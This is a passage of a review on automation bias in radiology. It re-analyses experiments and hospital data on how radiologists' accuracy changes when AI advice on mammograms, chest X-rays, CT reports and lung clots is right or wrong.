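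A negative result justified some reassurance. The program flagged 69% of the cancers and 4% of the healthy cases, so a negative result should divide the odds of cancer by about three, if it is independent of the radiologist's own evidence. A radiologist who first puts the chance of cancer at 20% should then lower it to about 7.5%, still well above the 2% at which the BI-RADS scale calls for biopsy. At this setting, a positive result is much stronger evidence and should multiply the odds by about 17.

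Almost all the downward switches, 161 of 168, were on examinations that the reader had rated 3 on a five-point scale of suspicion. In Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' counts, readers changed their minds more often about distorted tissue than about microcalcifications, which are tiny calcium deposits. But only 10 of the 46 changes on distortions were wrong, compared with 12 of the 17 on calcifications. These counts don't support the paper's statement that readers wrongly switched to negative more often on subtle signs, such as distortions, than on microcalcifications. Readers would have done better to keep their first readings of calcifications.

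### The effect on all cancers

The Nottingham figure of 32 points applies only to cancers that the AI missed. The estimated effect on overall sensitivity is that figure multiplied by the share of cancers that the AI misses. If the AI misses 10%, overall sensitivity falls by 3.2 points. To break even, readers need to gain 3.2 / 0.9, or about 3.6 points, on the other 90% of cancers.

| Share of cancers the AI misses | Loss in overall sensitivity | Gain needed on the other cancers |
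|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6 points | 1.7 points |
| 10% | 3.2 points | 3.6 points |
| 31% (as in Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' set) | 9.9 points | 14.4 points |
| 35% (as in the Nottingham set) | 11.2 points | 17.2 points |

The larger gains may not be possible. In 2004, readers without the program found 90% of the cancers that it had marked correctly, so its marks could have added at most ten points. Even if readers gain all ten points, a loss of 32 points on the cancers the AI misses lowers overall sensitivity when the AI misses more than about 24% of cancers.

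Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' results roughly fit this arithmetic. Their program missed 118 cancers. If these included all 39 cancers that the radiologists lost, the loss was 33%, close to the Nottingham figure. The 16 cancers the radiologists gained were too few to offset the 39 they lost. The match may be partly luck, since the two studies used different thresholds and some readings would have changed without any AI.

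AI support can also improve cancer detection overall. In the Swedish MASAI trial, sensitivity was 80.5% with AI-supported screening and 73.8% with standard double reading, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026).

The 32-point loss could be larger or smaller in practice. Two-thirds of the Nottingham cases were cancers, but only about 0.4% of women screened in North America have cancer, according to the Harvard vision researcher Wolfe in Diagnostic Imaging (2025). He notes that people more often miss what they are looking for when it is rare. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, accurate computer aids reduce this problem, but inaccurate ones lead to more missed cancers.

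Taib and colleagues recommend that manufacturers set their thresholds to miss as few cancers as possible, without adding marks. These aims conflict, because a program can usually catch more cancers only by marking more regions. In their study, median reading time was 25 seconds for mammograms with no marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more. A lower threshold would also make unmarked mammograms rarer and more likely to be healthy, so readers might trust the absence of marks even more in the few cases where the program still missed a cancer.

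## Chest X-ray experiments with wrong AI advice

In experiments with chest X-rays, researchers have planted three kinds of error in the AI advice. The advice missed a disease, reported one that wasn't there, or named the wrong one, such as pneumonia in a patient with a collapsed lung. Two of the designs also address a weakness of the Cologne experiment, in which harder cases may have explained part of the gap between right and wrong suggestions. In one, researchers randomly chose whether a reader saw an image with right or wrong advice. In the other, the same readers first judged every image without AI.

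### Poorly rated advice that radiologists still followed

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave eight chest X-ray cases to 138 radiologists and to 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. The radiologists averaged 7.2 years' experience, and about two-thirds were under 35. Each case came with a short clinical history and advice consisting of a list of findings and a main diagnosis.

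Human experts had prepared all the advice. Half of the participants believed it came from an AI model, and the others believed it came from an experienced radiologist. Gaube and colleagues described both sources as performing as well as experts. Each participant received right advice on six cases and wrong advice on two, chosen at random. The wrong advice included plausible findings that supported the wrong diagnosis.

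Participants used scales from one to seven to say how much they agreed with the findings, how useful the findings were, how much they trusted the source and whether they would consult it again. On average, radiologists rated wrong advice about one point lower than correct advice, and the other doctors rated it about 0.4 points lower.

The radiologists still accepted about half of the wrong diagnoses. Of the 138, 39 rejected both wrong diagnoses, 38 accepted both, and the remaining 61 must have accepted one. Gaube and colleagues report that radiologists did 40% better with right advice than with wrong advice. If this means percentage points, as their regression suggests, radiologists accepted about 90% of the right diagnoses. By the same arithmetic, the other doctors accepted about 75% of the right diagnoses and 62% of the wrong ones.

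Half probably overstates how many of the wrongly advised cases the radiologists got right, because Gaube and colleagues counted any rejection of a wrong diagnosis as correct, even if the participant's alternative was also wrong.

The average ratings don't establish that radiologists knowingly followed advice they thought was poor. The average would also fall by one point if the half who rejected the wrong advice rated it two points lower and the half who accepted it rated it like any other advice. The effect of the label is better evidence on this question. Radiologists rated advice about half a point lower when they believed it came from an AI, but their diagnoses were just as accurate. A hospital that asks its radiologists what they think of a program may therefore not learn how often they follow its mistakes.

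Gaube and colleagues call the participants who accepted both wrong diagnoses "susceptible" and those who rejected both "critical", and conclude that individuals vary widely. Two wrong cases per person are too few to support this. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of accepting each wrong diagnosis, about a quarter (34 or 35 people) would accept both and another quarter would reject both. The actual numbers, 38 and 39, are close enough to this that they could be due to chance. Chance would also explain why none of the personal characteristics they measured predicted who was susceptible.

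Wrong advice had a particularly large effect on two X-rays with abnormalities in places readers often overlook, behind the heart and at the top of the lung. A reader who never checks those places has little reason to doubt advice that doesn't mention them.

Because each X-ray came with right advice for some participants and wrong advice for others, differences in case difficulty cannot explain the results. But Gaube and colleagues did not have anyone read the X-rays without advice, so it is unclear how much right advice helped and wrong advice harmed. Participants also saw the advice together with the image, whereas doctors usually form their own view before they ask a colleague. The online format may have encouraged quick agreement, since the researchers told participants that all eight cases would take 10 to 15 minutes.

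### Lung cancers that readers had found without AI

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) directly measured the harm from wrong AI advice in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*. Six radiologists at a Rhode Island hospital, with 1 to 14 years of experience, read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart. Half the X-rays showed lung cancer. For each X-ray, the radiologists decided whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan.

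In the first session the radiologists had no AI. In the other three they saw the word "normal" or "abnormal" in the corner of the image, and the experimenter also read the result aloud. Atalay, a chest radiologist, had chosen all the results. He made 12 of the 90 wrong, calling four cancers normal and eight healthy X-rays abnormal. The results were the same in all three sessions, but the radiologists believed they were testing a different AI program each time.

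In one session, the radiologists were told that the hospital would keep the AI's result in the patient's record, and in another that it would delete the result. In the last session, they were again told that the result would be kept, and a box outlined the suspicious region whenever the AI labeled an X-ray abnormal. The table shows the error rates, as estimated by a statistical model, on the 12 X-rays for which the AI's result was wrong.

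| Session | Cancers missed (4 X-rays wrongly called normal) | Healthy patients sent for CT (8 X-rays wrongly called abnormal) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Without AI, the radiologists almost never missed these four cancers. When the AI called them normal, they missed between a fifth and a third. All the increases over the session without AI were statistically significant except the one for false alarms with a box, where the p-value was 0.052. (The paper's abstract wrongly includes this one among the significant results.)

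The unaided session always came first, as in the Nottingham mammography study, but that is a smaller problem here. Missed cancers and false alarms both increased, each in the direction of the AI's wrong result. If radiologists had only become more reluctant to order scans, they would have missed more cancers but raised fewer false alarms.

False alarms fell in the Nottingham study but rose sharply in the Rhode Island one. One possible reason is that the Nottingham program's low scores could reassure readers, whereas the label "abnormal" in Rhode Island didn't show how uncertain the result was. The healthy X-rays in Rhode Island must also have looked suspicious, since the radiologists wanted a scan for half of them even without AI.

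Some of the extra scans may have been reasonable. The simulated AI labeled 41 of the 45 X-rays with cancer abnormal, and 8 of the 45 healthy ones. If its results were independent of the radiologist's own evidence, an "abnormal" result should multiply the odds of cancer by about five, and a "normal" result should divide them by about nine. Suppose a radiologist orders a scan whenever the probability of cancer is above 10%. An "abnormal" result then justifies a scan even if the radiologist had put the probability at only 3%, but a "normal" result justifies dropping a planned scan only if the radiologist had put it at about 50% or less. The missed cancers are therefore harder to defend than the false alarms, at least where the radiologist had been fairly sure of cancer. Bernstein and colleagues did not ask for probabilities, and the radiologists knew only that the AI's AUC was above 0.85, so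 we can't tell from the experiment how many of these decisions were mistakes in reasoning.

The evidence about the record and the box is weaker. Radiologists raised fewer false alarms when they thought the hospital would delete the AI's result (p = 0.03). Bernstein and colleagues suggest that people are less willing to contradict an AI when there is a record of the disagreement, which fits the worry about legal liability that some participants in the Munich aneurysm study expressed. But the difference was about two decisions out of 40. Five radiologists judged eight X-rays each, after Bernstein and colleagues excluded a sixth who had guessed that the experiment was about his or her own behaviour. Radiologists also missed fewer cancers when they thought the result would be deleted, but that difference was not significant.

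Radiologists missed 33.0% of the cancers that the AI had called normal when its advice came without boxes, and 20.7% in the session with boxes. This difference is likewise about two or three decisions out of 20. It is also odd, because X-rays that the AI called normal had no box in either case. Bernstein and colleagues think that boxes on other X-rays may have saved the radiologists effort, leaving more attention for the unmarked ones. The session with boxes also always came last, so the radiologists may have done better because it was their fourth look at the same images.

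When the AI was right, the radiologists were more accurate in all three AI sessions than without AI, and they found more cancers with the box than without it. Wrong results therefore did harm in sessions where the AI was otherwise helpful. The AI had little effect on the radiologists' confidence, so they could not have relied on a feeling of doubt to recognize wrong results.

All six participants also co-authored the paper, but Bernstein and colleagues did not tell them about the deception until the study was over. The size of the effect is very uncertain because the estimate comes from five readers at one hospital. The 95% confidence interval for missed cancers in the session with kept results and no box runs from 21.5% to 46.9%.

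### Wrong advice with an explanation

In *Care to Explain?* (2024), published in the journal *Radiology*, Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues compared two ways for an AI to explain its advice on a chest X-ray. A local explanation was a box around the part of the X-ray that supposedly led to the diagnosis. A global explanation was a typical X-ray of the suggested disease, shown next to the patient's, with a note that the AI had found the two similar.

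The participants were 132 radiologists and 88 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, and three-quarters of the 220 were residents. They worked online through the eight cases from Gaube and colleagues' experiment, again with correct advice on six and wrong advice on two. Each participant saw one randomly assigned kind of explanation. Participants had to open the X-ray before the advice appeared, but they did not record a diagnosis at that point, so the study has no record of their unaided readings.

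| Advice | Correct diagnoses with local explanations | Correct diagnoses with global explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 541 of 583 (92.8%) | 617 of 723 (85.3%) |
| Wrong | 45 of 191 (23.6%) | 62 of 238 (26.1%) |

When the advice was right, participants did significantly better with local explanations. Most of the advantage came from two cases. In one, 97% of participants who saw a box correctly diagnosed a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest, compared with 80% of those who saw a typical image instead. In the other, a broken rib, the figures were 64% and 46%. Both abnormalities are easy to overlook, and a box shows the reader where to look. More than a third of the participants who saw a box for the broken rib still did not give the right diagnosis, so they were not simply copying the AI.

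With wrong advice, the difference between the explanations was not significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a sizeable one. A rough calculation from the counts in the table allows for local explanations lowering accuracy by as much as 11 percentage points or raising it by as much as 6. There is some reason to suspect harm, because Prinster and colleagues also found that local explanations led participants to agree with the advice faster, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

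Participants spent only slightly longer on wrong advice than on right advice, averaging 19.6 versus 19.0 seconds with local explanations and 23.5 versus 22.7 seconds with global ones. Yet the radiologists rated wrong advice 1.23 points less useful than right advice on a scale from −4 to 4, while the other doctors rated it only 0.39 points lower. As in Gaube and colleagues' experiment, radiologists were better than other doctors at telling good advice from bad when rating it.

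The AI also gave a confidence level between 65% and 94%. Prinster and colleagues assigned these levels at random, so high confidence was no sign that the advice was right, although users should be able to rely on the confidence level of a well-made program. When the advice was right, radiologists did better with local than with global explanations only if the stated confidence was low, while the other doctors did so only if it was high. Prinster and colleagues suggest that radiologists are especially sceptical of unsure advice with a global explanation, and that other doctors are especially impressed by confident advice with a local one.

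Across all rows of the table, doctors diagnosed 75.7% of cases correctly with local explanations and 70.7% with global ones. Accepting every AI suggestion would have given about 75%, so doctors with global explanations would have done better by copying the AI. The same was true of the less experienced readers in the Cologne experiment.

Participants in Prinster and colleagues' experiment gave the correct diagnosis in 25% of the cases with wrong advice, whereas 44% of the answers in Gaube and colleagues' experiment counted as correct. Both experiments used the same images and wrong diagnoses, but Prinster and colleagues required the right diagnosis, while rejecting the wrong one was enough in the earlier experiment. This scoring difference probably explains part of the gap, though Prinster and colleagues' participants also saw explanations and were less experienced.

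That experiment had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether a box is better than advice alone. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looking for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 83.8% with an AI that explained its output and 79.1% with one that did not. Both groups found 90.4% of the diseased cases, so the gain must have come from fewer false alarms.

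### Errors in AI-drafted reports

Newer programs based on language models can draft the whole report for the radiologist to edit. An error in the draft stays in the patient's report unless the radiologist notices and removes it, whereas in the experiments above the reader still had to decide each case. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent, confident text makes automation bias more likely, but found no direct test of this in the studies reviewed.

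*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024) describes a pilot experiment with errors planted in simulated AI drafts of radiology reports, for chest CT scans rather than X-rays. Three readers each reported on 20 scans. For half of the scans, they started from a standard template for a normal chest. For the other half, they started from a draft that the language model GPT-4 had made by inserting findings from the original report into such a template. Half of the drafts contained one to three deliberate errors, such as an invented or missing finding. Each scan went to some readers with a draft and to others without one.

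The drafts cut the average reporting time by about a quarter, from 573 to 435 seconds. Some of that saving came from less typing, but the readers may also have spent less time searching the scan. The pilot is too small to separate these effects reliably. The three readers completed only about 30 reports from drafts, and about 15 of those drafts contained errors.

Planting errors in half the drafts is realistic for some programs. According to RSNA, radiology researcher Hong found that between 28% and 67% of AI reports were acceptable, depending on the model, and that rates of hallucination (invented content) ranged from 5% to 55%. The better programs do nearly as well as radiologists. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, describes a large chest X-ray study in which reviewers accepted 70.5% of AI reports and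 73.3% of radiologists' reports. They judged that findings were missing from 18.5% and 17.8%, respectively.

AI drafts can also improve readers' overall accuracy. EMJ's *AI Tools Can Improve Accuracy in Radiograph Reporting* describes a study in which eight readers reported on 35 bedside chest X-rays. They were more accurate when AI had already filled in a structured report, and the novices caught up with the more experienced readers. This result combines cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so the readers could still have been less accurate when the AI was wrong.

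### Differences between the designs

| Experiment | Readers | Cases | Wrong advice | Unaided reads | Gain from right advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaube and colleagues | 138 radiologists, 127 other doctors | 8 X-rays | 25% of cases | No | Not measured |
| Bernstein and colleagues | 5 radiologists | 90 X-rays | 13% of cases | Yes, by the same readers | Measured |
| Prinster and colleagues | 132 radiologists, 88 other doctors | 8 X-rays | 25% of cases | No | Only local against global explanations |
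| *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* | 3 readers | 20 CT scans | Half of the drafts | Yes, by other readers | Only drafts against templates |

The two large experiments give the best evidence that many doctors accept wrong advice, but half of Gaube and colleagues' radiologists might have misdiagnosed the same X-rays without the advice. The best evidence that wrong advice causes errors comes from Bernstein and colleagues' small Rhode Island experiment, whose five readers may not be typical.

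The Rhode Island study also had the most realistic error rate. Its simulated AI was wrong on about one case in eight. Bernstein and colleagues cite a review in which AI systems for chest X-rays averaged 87% sensitivity and 89% specificity, so they were wrong on roughly one case in eight or nine. The radiologists were told the truth about the simulated AI's accuracy, and unlike the readers in Cologne, they had no run of training cases with perfect AI advice to raise their expectations. Misplaced trust in an unusually bad program is therefore a weaker explanation for their errors.

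EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* reports on a 2026 study in which AI made readers faster but not more accurate. Average accuracy could have stayed the same because readers ignored the AI, or because they followed it both when it was right and when it was wrong, so that the gains and losses cancelled out.

None of these experimenters asked for the probability of disease before and after the advice, so they could not compare the change with the Bayesian benchmark. Agarwal and colleagues collected these probabilities in their chest X-ray experiment, which used a real AI's predictions, including its natural errors.

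## The 227-radiologist experiment: what AI predictions did to accuracy

Agarwal and colleagues first reported their experiment in July 2023 in a working paper of the National Bureau of Economic Research, which does not peer-review such papers. The current version dates from 12 August 2026. The experiment used CheXpert, an AI from 2019, so the results on its accuracy may not apply to newer programs.

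### Readers and cases

The 324 cases came from Stanford University's healthcare system. Each included a chest X-ray and a clinical history, which contained the ordering doctor's notes, the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. The radiologists read cases under four conditions: the X-ray alone, the X-ray with the history, the X-ray with the AI's probabilities, and the X-ray with both. Agarwal and colleagues could therefore compare the value of the AI's predictions with that of the clinical history, which the AI did not have.

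Most of the 227 radiologists worked for teleradiology companies, which read images remotely for hospitals. About 14% were based in the United States, but all 227 routinely diagnosed US patients. About 60% had used AI tools in radiology. They were about as accurate as the Stanford radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays.

Readers used a slider to give the probability of each possible abnormality. Unless they had definitively ruled it out, they also decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity and cardiomediastinal abnormality (one affecting the heart or the central part of the chest).

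Before they started, the readers received information about the AI's accuracy, looked at 50 example X-rays with its output and had to answer comprehension questions correctly. In a survey at the end, only 16% said the AI was inaccurate.

### Why the experiment needed three designs

Agarwal and colleagues had each radiologist read cases both with and without AI. Radiologists differ widely in skill, so comparing a group that had AI with one that did not would have required a very large number of them, and they are expensive to recruit. The researchers carried out the within-radiologist comparison in three ways.

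| Design | Radiologists | What each radiologist read | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reading | 159 | 60 patients once each, 15 per condition | Nobody read the same patient with and without AI |
| Four sessions | 33 | 60 patients four times each, once per condition | Readers might remember a patient or the AI's prediction |
| Before and after | 35 | 50 patients without AI, then the same 50 with it | A second look could itself change the answer |

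The single-reading design was enough to measure the average effect of AI, but Agarwal and colleagues also needed each radiologist's unaided read of the same X-ray to compare that radiologist's probability with the Bayesian benchmark. They got these reads from the four-session design, which left at least two weeks between sessions. They recruited the radiologists for this design from the VinMec health system in Vietnam, which could guarantee that its staff would take part for several months.

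The researchers also checked whether the readers remembered the AI's predictions. Readers moved towards a prediction when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session. The before-and-after design also kept the AI's predictions from influencing the unaided read, because that read came first.

The VinMec radiologists received no payment. In the other two designs, the researchers paid per case, and some randomly chosen radiologists could also win a $120 bonus. Their chance of winning fell as the squared difference between their stated probabilities and the diagnostic standard grew, so they had the best chance if they reported what they believed. A reader who believes that the chance of disease is 30% has an expected squared error of 0.21 if she says 30%, but 0.30 if she says zero. The bonus did not significantly change accuracy, so there is no sign that more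 effort would have improved the readings, although a larger bonus might have had more effect.

### How much depends on the expert panel

The five chest specialists who set the diagnostic standard saw each X-ray and its clinical history but not the AI's predictions. In more than a quarter of the judgements on the two main findings, their average probability was not statistically distinguishable from the 50% cut-off, so the standard's answer in those cases was close to arbitrary.

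Measured against the panel, the AI had an AUC of 0.85 and beat 78% of the radiologists. When Agarwal and colleagues left out the ambiguous cases, it beat 61%. When they replaced the panel with the average opinion of the other participants, it beat only 43% to 48%, even though the two standards agreed on about 89% of cases.

The panel is probably the better reference, because its members were experienced specialists. Radiologists may also share mistakes that the AI does not make, and a standard built from the participants' own readings would count those mistakes as correct. But the panel members were radiologists too, and may have made some of the same mistakes. The claim that the AI outperformed most participants is therefore less certain than the results on how they used its advice.

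### No gain on average

Without AI assistance, the radiologists' probabilities differed from the AI's predictions by an average of 21 percentage points. Seeing the predictions reduced that difference by 18.3%, or about four points.

AI predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, even though the AI was more accurate than most of them and they moved towards its predictions. Without AI or clinical history, their probabilities were on average 22.6 percentage points from the diagnostic standard, which counts as 100% when a finding is present and zero when it is absent. AI increased that distance by 0.3 points, a change that was not statistically significant. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard error, runs from an improvement of 0.5 points to a worsening of 1.1.

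The clinical history brought readers 0.9 points closer to the standard, an improvement of 4.0%. This small gain shows that the readers could use extra information, and the experiment was large enough to detect a benefit of that size from the AI. The comparison slightly favours the history because the experts who set the standard had also seen it.

The AI's average effect also depends somewhat on the standard used to score readers. When Agarwal and colleagues used the panel's average probability instead of its yes-or-no answer, AI brought readers 0.6 points closer to the standard. It moved them 1.9 points further away when the standard was the reads of other participants who had seen only the X-ray. That standard favors unaided readers because it consists of unaided reads. AI did not produce a large average benefit under any of the standards.

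Readers also spent about six seconds longer on each patient with AI, an increase of about 4%. In the Munich aneurysm study, by contrast, very experienced readers were faster with AI. One possible reason is that the Munich program marked places in the image, whereas CheXpert gave only a list of probabilities, which took time to read and did not show where to look.

Combining radiologists' own readings with the AI's predictions could improve accuracy. Among X-rays to which the AI gave similar predictions, radiologists reading without AI gave higher probabilities when disease was present than when it was absent, so their readings contained information that the AI's predictions lacked. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that a statistical combination of a reader's unaided probability and the AI's prediction would have an AUC of 0.88, higher than that of 86% of the radiologists.

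### Where the AI helped and where it hurt

The average effect was roughly zero because gains on some cases offset losses on others. Radiologists who saw the AI's prediction came closer to the standard when it put the probability of a finding below 20%. They did worse when the prediction was in the middle of the range, both in their own probabilities and in their decisions about follow-up. The AI seldom gave a probability above 80%, so the experiment provides little evidence on how radiologists respond to predictions that high.

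The losses occurred because the AI overestimated the chance of disease and readers raised their estimates in response. Where the AI predicted between 20% and 60%, readers who saw the prediction gave higher probabilities than readers who did not, but most of the patients were healthy. In the single-reading design, the AI's predictions averaged about 31%, while the panel found airspace opacity in about 16% of cases and a cardiomediastinal abnormality in about 13%. A prediction of 30% was therefore about average for this program and not a warning sign. A radiologist who had put the chance of disease at 10% and took the AI's 30% at face value would raise her estimate, usually for a patient without the disease.

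A second analysis of the data, which the researchers have published as a dataset called Collab-CXR, fits this explanation. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analyzed readings by 140 of the radiologists on 15 findings. They measured error as how far a radiologist's probability was from the panel's average. Seeing the AI's prediction increased the radiologists' error by 2.9 points when the prediction was 20 to 40 points too high, and reduced it by 2.7 points when the prediction was 20 to 40 points too low.

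A wrong prediction could help, probably because the readers themselves tended to overestimate how likely a finding was. In the main analysis, their probabilities averaged 23%, although the two findings were present in only about 15% of cases. A prediction that was too low could therefore bring an overestimate closer to the truth.

When the AI was off by more than 80 points, readers' error rose by almost 17 points. Only 371 readings fell into this group, compared with more than 176,000 where the AI was off by less than 20. Yu and colleagues also caution that they could not separate the effect of a bad prediction from that of a difficult case, because CheXpert's errors occurred naturally.

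Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the cases by what the radiologist had said without AI. AI helped readers who had been unsure and hurt those who had been confident that disease was absent. This result is less secure, because the same unaided read both determines a case's group and serves as the baseline for measuring the change. Suppose a radiologist reading a healthy patient's X-ray would say 10% on some days and 30% on others. If she said 10% the first time, her next answer will on average be higher and therefore worse, even without AI. If she said 30%, her next answer will on average be lower and therefore better. Some of the apparent harm to confident readers, and some of the benefit to unsure ones, may be chance variation. Sorting by the AI's prediction avoids the problem, since the prediction for an X-ray never changes.

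### Why extra information should not hurt

A radiologist who understood exactly what the AI's output meant would use a prediction only if it improved her decisions. Over many cases with the same prediction, she should do at least as well with it as without it, though she could do worse on a single patient. Agarwal and colleagues therefore take the harm from uncertain predictions as proof that the radiologists were not combining the evidence correctly.

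That argument holds for whatever the reader is trying to achieve, but the researchers' measures are slightly different. Suppose a radiologist alone puts the chance of disease at 10%, and the AI's evidence should raise it to 40%, because 40% of patients like this one have the disease. If she stays at 10%, she will be 90 points off for those patients and 10 points off for the rest, an average of 42. If she correctly moves to 40%, she will be 60 points off for those patients and 40 points off for the rest, an average of 48, so she ends up further from the diagnostic standard despite reasoning perfectly. Similarly, a reader who accepts several false alarms to avoid one miss may make more wrong decisions after using good evidence correctly.

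The harm alone therefore does not answer the question, but Agarwal and colleagues also estimated how a Bayesian reader would have judged the same cases. That reader would have come closer to the standard, including where the AI was uncertain. Where the AI predicted between 20% and 60%, the Bayesian reader would on average have lowered the probability of disease, whereas the radiologists raised it. The scoring cannot explain why the radiologists moved in the wrong direction. This conclusion depends on the estimated Bayesian benchmark being right.

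The experiment rules out only that radiologists both updated correctly and held correct beliefs about the AI. A radiologist who applied Bayes' rule correctly but believed the AI's probabilities were accurate when they were actually too high could have made the same mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the pattern to radiologists giving the AI's evidence too little weight and treating it as independent of their own. They conclude that most cases should go to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone.

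### Which radiologists benefited

On the two main findings, 48% of the radiologists did better with AI than without it. About half would appear to improve by chance even if AI had no effect on anyone, so this figure doesn't show that AI helps some radiologists and harms others.

After correcting for this kind of noise, Yu and colleagues still found that the estimated effects of AI ranged from a 1.3-point increase in error to a 1.4-point reduction, on a scale where the radiologists' unaided errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. They then tried to use years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools to predict who would benefit, but the radiologists predicted to benefit more gained 0.07 points and those predicted to benefit less gained 0.09.

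Unaided skill did not reliably predict how much a radiologist benefited from AI either. A simple comparison suggested that weaker radiologists gained much more, but Yu and colleagues showed that this came from the same kind of chance variation, since bad luck on the unaided cases makes a radiologist look both weaker and more improved. When they measured skill on one set of cases and the benefit of AI on another, the relationship was no longer significant. Radiologists who were better without AI generally remained better with it.

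Experience did matter in the Cologne and Munich experiments, where the least experienced readers were the most easily misled. These results are compatible with those of Yu and colleagues, who measured the net effect over all cases. In Munich, the inexperienced readers lost the most from false marks but also gained the most from correct ones, and such gains and losses can cancel out. Another difference is that the inexperienced readers in Munich had at most a year of neuroradiology, whereas the less experienced half in Yu and colleagues' analysis included radiologists with up to six years of experience.

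Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, looked at all 227 radiologists and added a measure of how well they knew their own accuracy. A reader who gives a finding a 10% probability counts as 90% confident that it is absent. Martin compared each reader's average confidence across all unaided answers with the share of those answers that were correct. Like Yu and colleagues, he measured these traits on different cases from those he used for the unaided baseline.

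Readers gained more from AI if they were less accurate or had a smaller gap between their confidence and accuracy. The gain was 0.685 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in accuracy and 0.493 points higher for each standard deviation decrease in the gap. Neither relationship was significant when Martin tested it without the other. More accurate readers tended to have smaller gaps, so the two opposing relationships offset each other when either trait was tested alone.

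| Sample | Change in gain per SD of higher accuracy | Change in gain per SD of a smaller confidence gap |
|---|---|---|
| All 227 radiologists | −0.685 (p = 0.005) | +0.493 (p = 0.026) |
| Single reading (159) | −0.748 (p = 0.061) | +0.481 (p = 0.174) |
| Four sessions (33) | −0.412 (p = 0.004) | +0.153 (p = 0.302) |
| Before and after (35) | −0.697 (p = 0.052) | +0.812 (p = 0.009) |
| Subsample of 140 | −0.431 (p = 0.195) | +0.337 (p = 0.246) |

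The directions are the same in every row, but the evidence on the confidence gap is weak. That evidence is strongest in the before-and-after design, where a reader's improvement includes the benefit of a second look. Readers who know their own limits might make better use of that second look. The measure is also coarse, because a reader who is overconfident on some findings and underconfident on others can have no gap on average. When Martin used a finer measure, comparing stated probabilities with the frequency of disease in ten bands, the relationship was not significant (p = 0.238).

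Martin did not preregister the analysis, and he was testing for a pattern found in an earlier experiment on non-experts, which he co-authored. His result is a reason to study self-knowledge further, but it is too weak for a hospital to use in deciding which radiologists should have AI.

### Why one paper reports 73% and the other 90%

In Agarwal and colleagues' paper, radiologists make the correct decision in 73.2% of cases. In Martin's paper, the same radiologists are 90.1% accurate without AI and 90.6% accurate with it. The two papers measure accuracy on different findings and score different answers.

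| Findings | What counts as the reader's answer | Agreement with the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Two broad findings | Whether to recommend treatment or follow-up | 73% |
| Two broad findings | Whether the stated probability exceeds 50% | About 81% |
| A wider group of findings with AI predictions | Whether the stated probability exceeds 50% | About 91% |
| Martin's 15 findings | Whether the stated probability exceeds 50% | About 90% |

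The two middle rows come from a check in Agarwal and colleagues' appendix, which covers readings with clinical history but without AI.

Readers recommend follow-up even when they put the probability of disease well below 50%. The median radiologist treated a false alarm as half as bad as a miss, which makes follow-up worthwhile at any probability above about 33%. If a reader gives a healthy patient a 40% chance of disease and recommends follow-up, Agarwal and colleagues count the reader as wrong, while Martin counts the reader as right. Willingness to recommend follow-up also explains much of the difference between groups of readers. The Vietnamese radiologists recommended follow-up in 40% of cases and were correct in 68%, while those in the before-and-after design recommended it in 23% and were correct in 79%, even though the two groups' probabilities were about equally close to the standard.

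The wider list raises the score because it includes rare findings, such as a shoulder fracture, which readers can nearly always rule out correctly. Even for the two broad findings, someone who declared every patient clear would miss every case of disease but still agree with the panel about 85% of the time, more often than the radiologists did on either count.

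## What radiologists do with AI in hospitals and screening programmes

Data from hospitals and screening programmes cover real patients and the mistakes AI programs actually make. But they seldom include what the radiologist thought before seeing the AI's output, and often nobody establishes whether the radiologist or the AI was right.

### Agreement about blood clots in the lungs

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studies an AI program that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot blocking an artery in the lungs. Without treatment, more than 30% of patients die. Doctors who suspect a clot order a CT scan with contrast dye, and a radiologist searches hundreds of cross-sections for dark gaps in the bright vessels.

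The data cover 117,063 scans read by 389 radiologists at eight sites of an academic health system between 2012 and 2024. The sites introduced the FDA-cleared AI program between August 2019 and July 2022, so many of the scans predate it. Only 53,880 scans, read by 169 radiologists, have an AI result.

When the program detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows an orange alert with a preview of the suspicious spot. Otherwise it shows a grey indicator. In 99.7% of cases, the typical radiologist had opened the scan before the alert arrived, so the program worked more as a second opinion than as a way of sorting the queue.

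On average, radiologists agreed with 84.1% of the program's flags and 97.2% of its negative results. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept negative results more readily than flags. But the full breakdown of the 53,880 scans suggests that the gap may just reflect how rare clots are.

| | Radiologist diagnosed a clot | Radiologist diagnosed no clot |
|---|---|---|
| AI flagged a clot | 8.92% | 1.74% |
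| AI flagged nothing | 1.57% | 87.77% |

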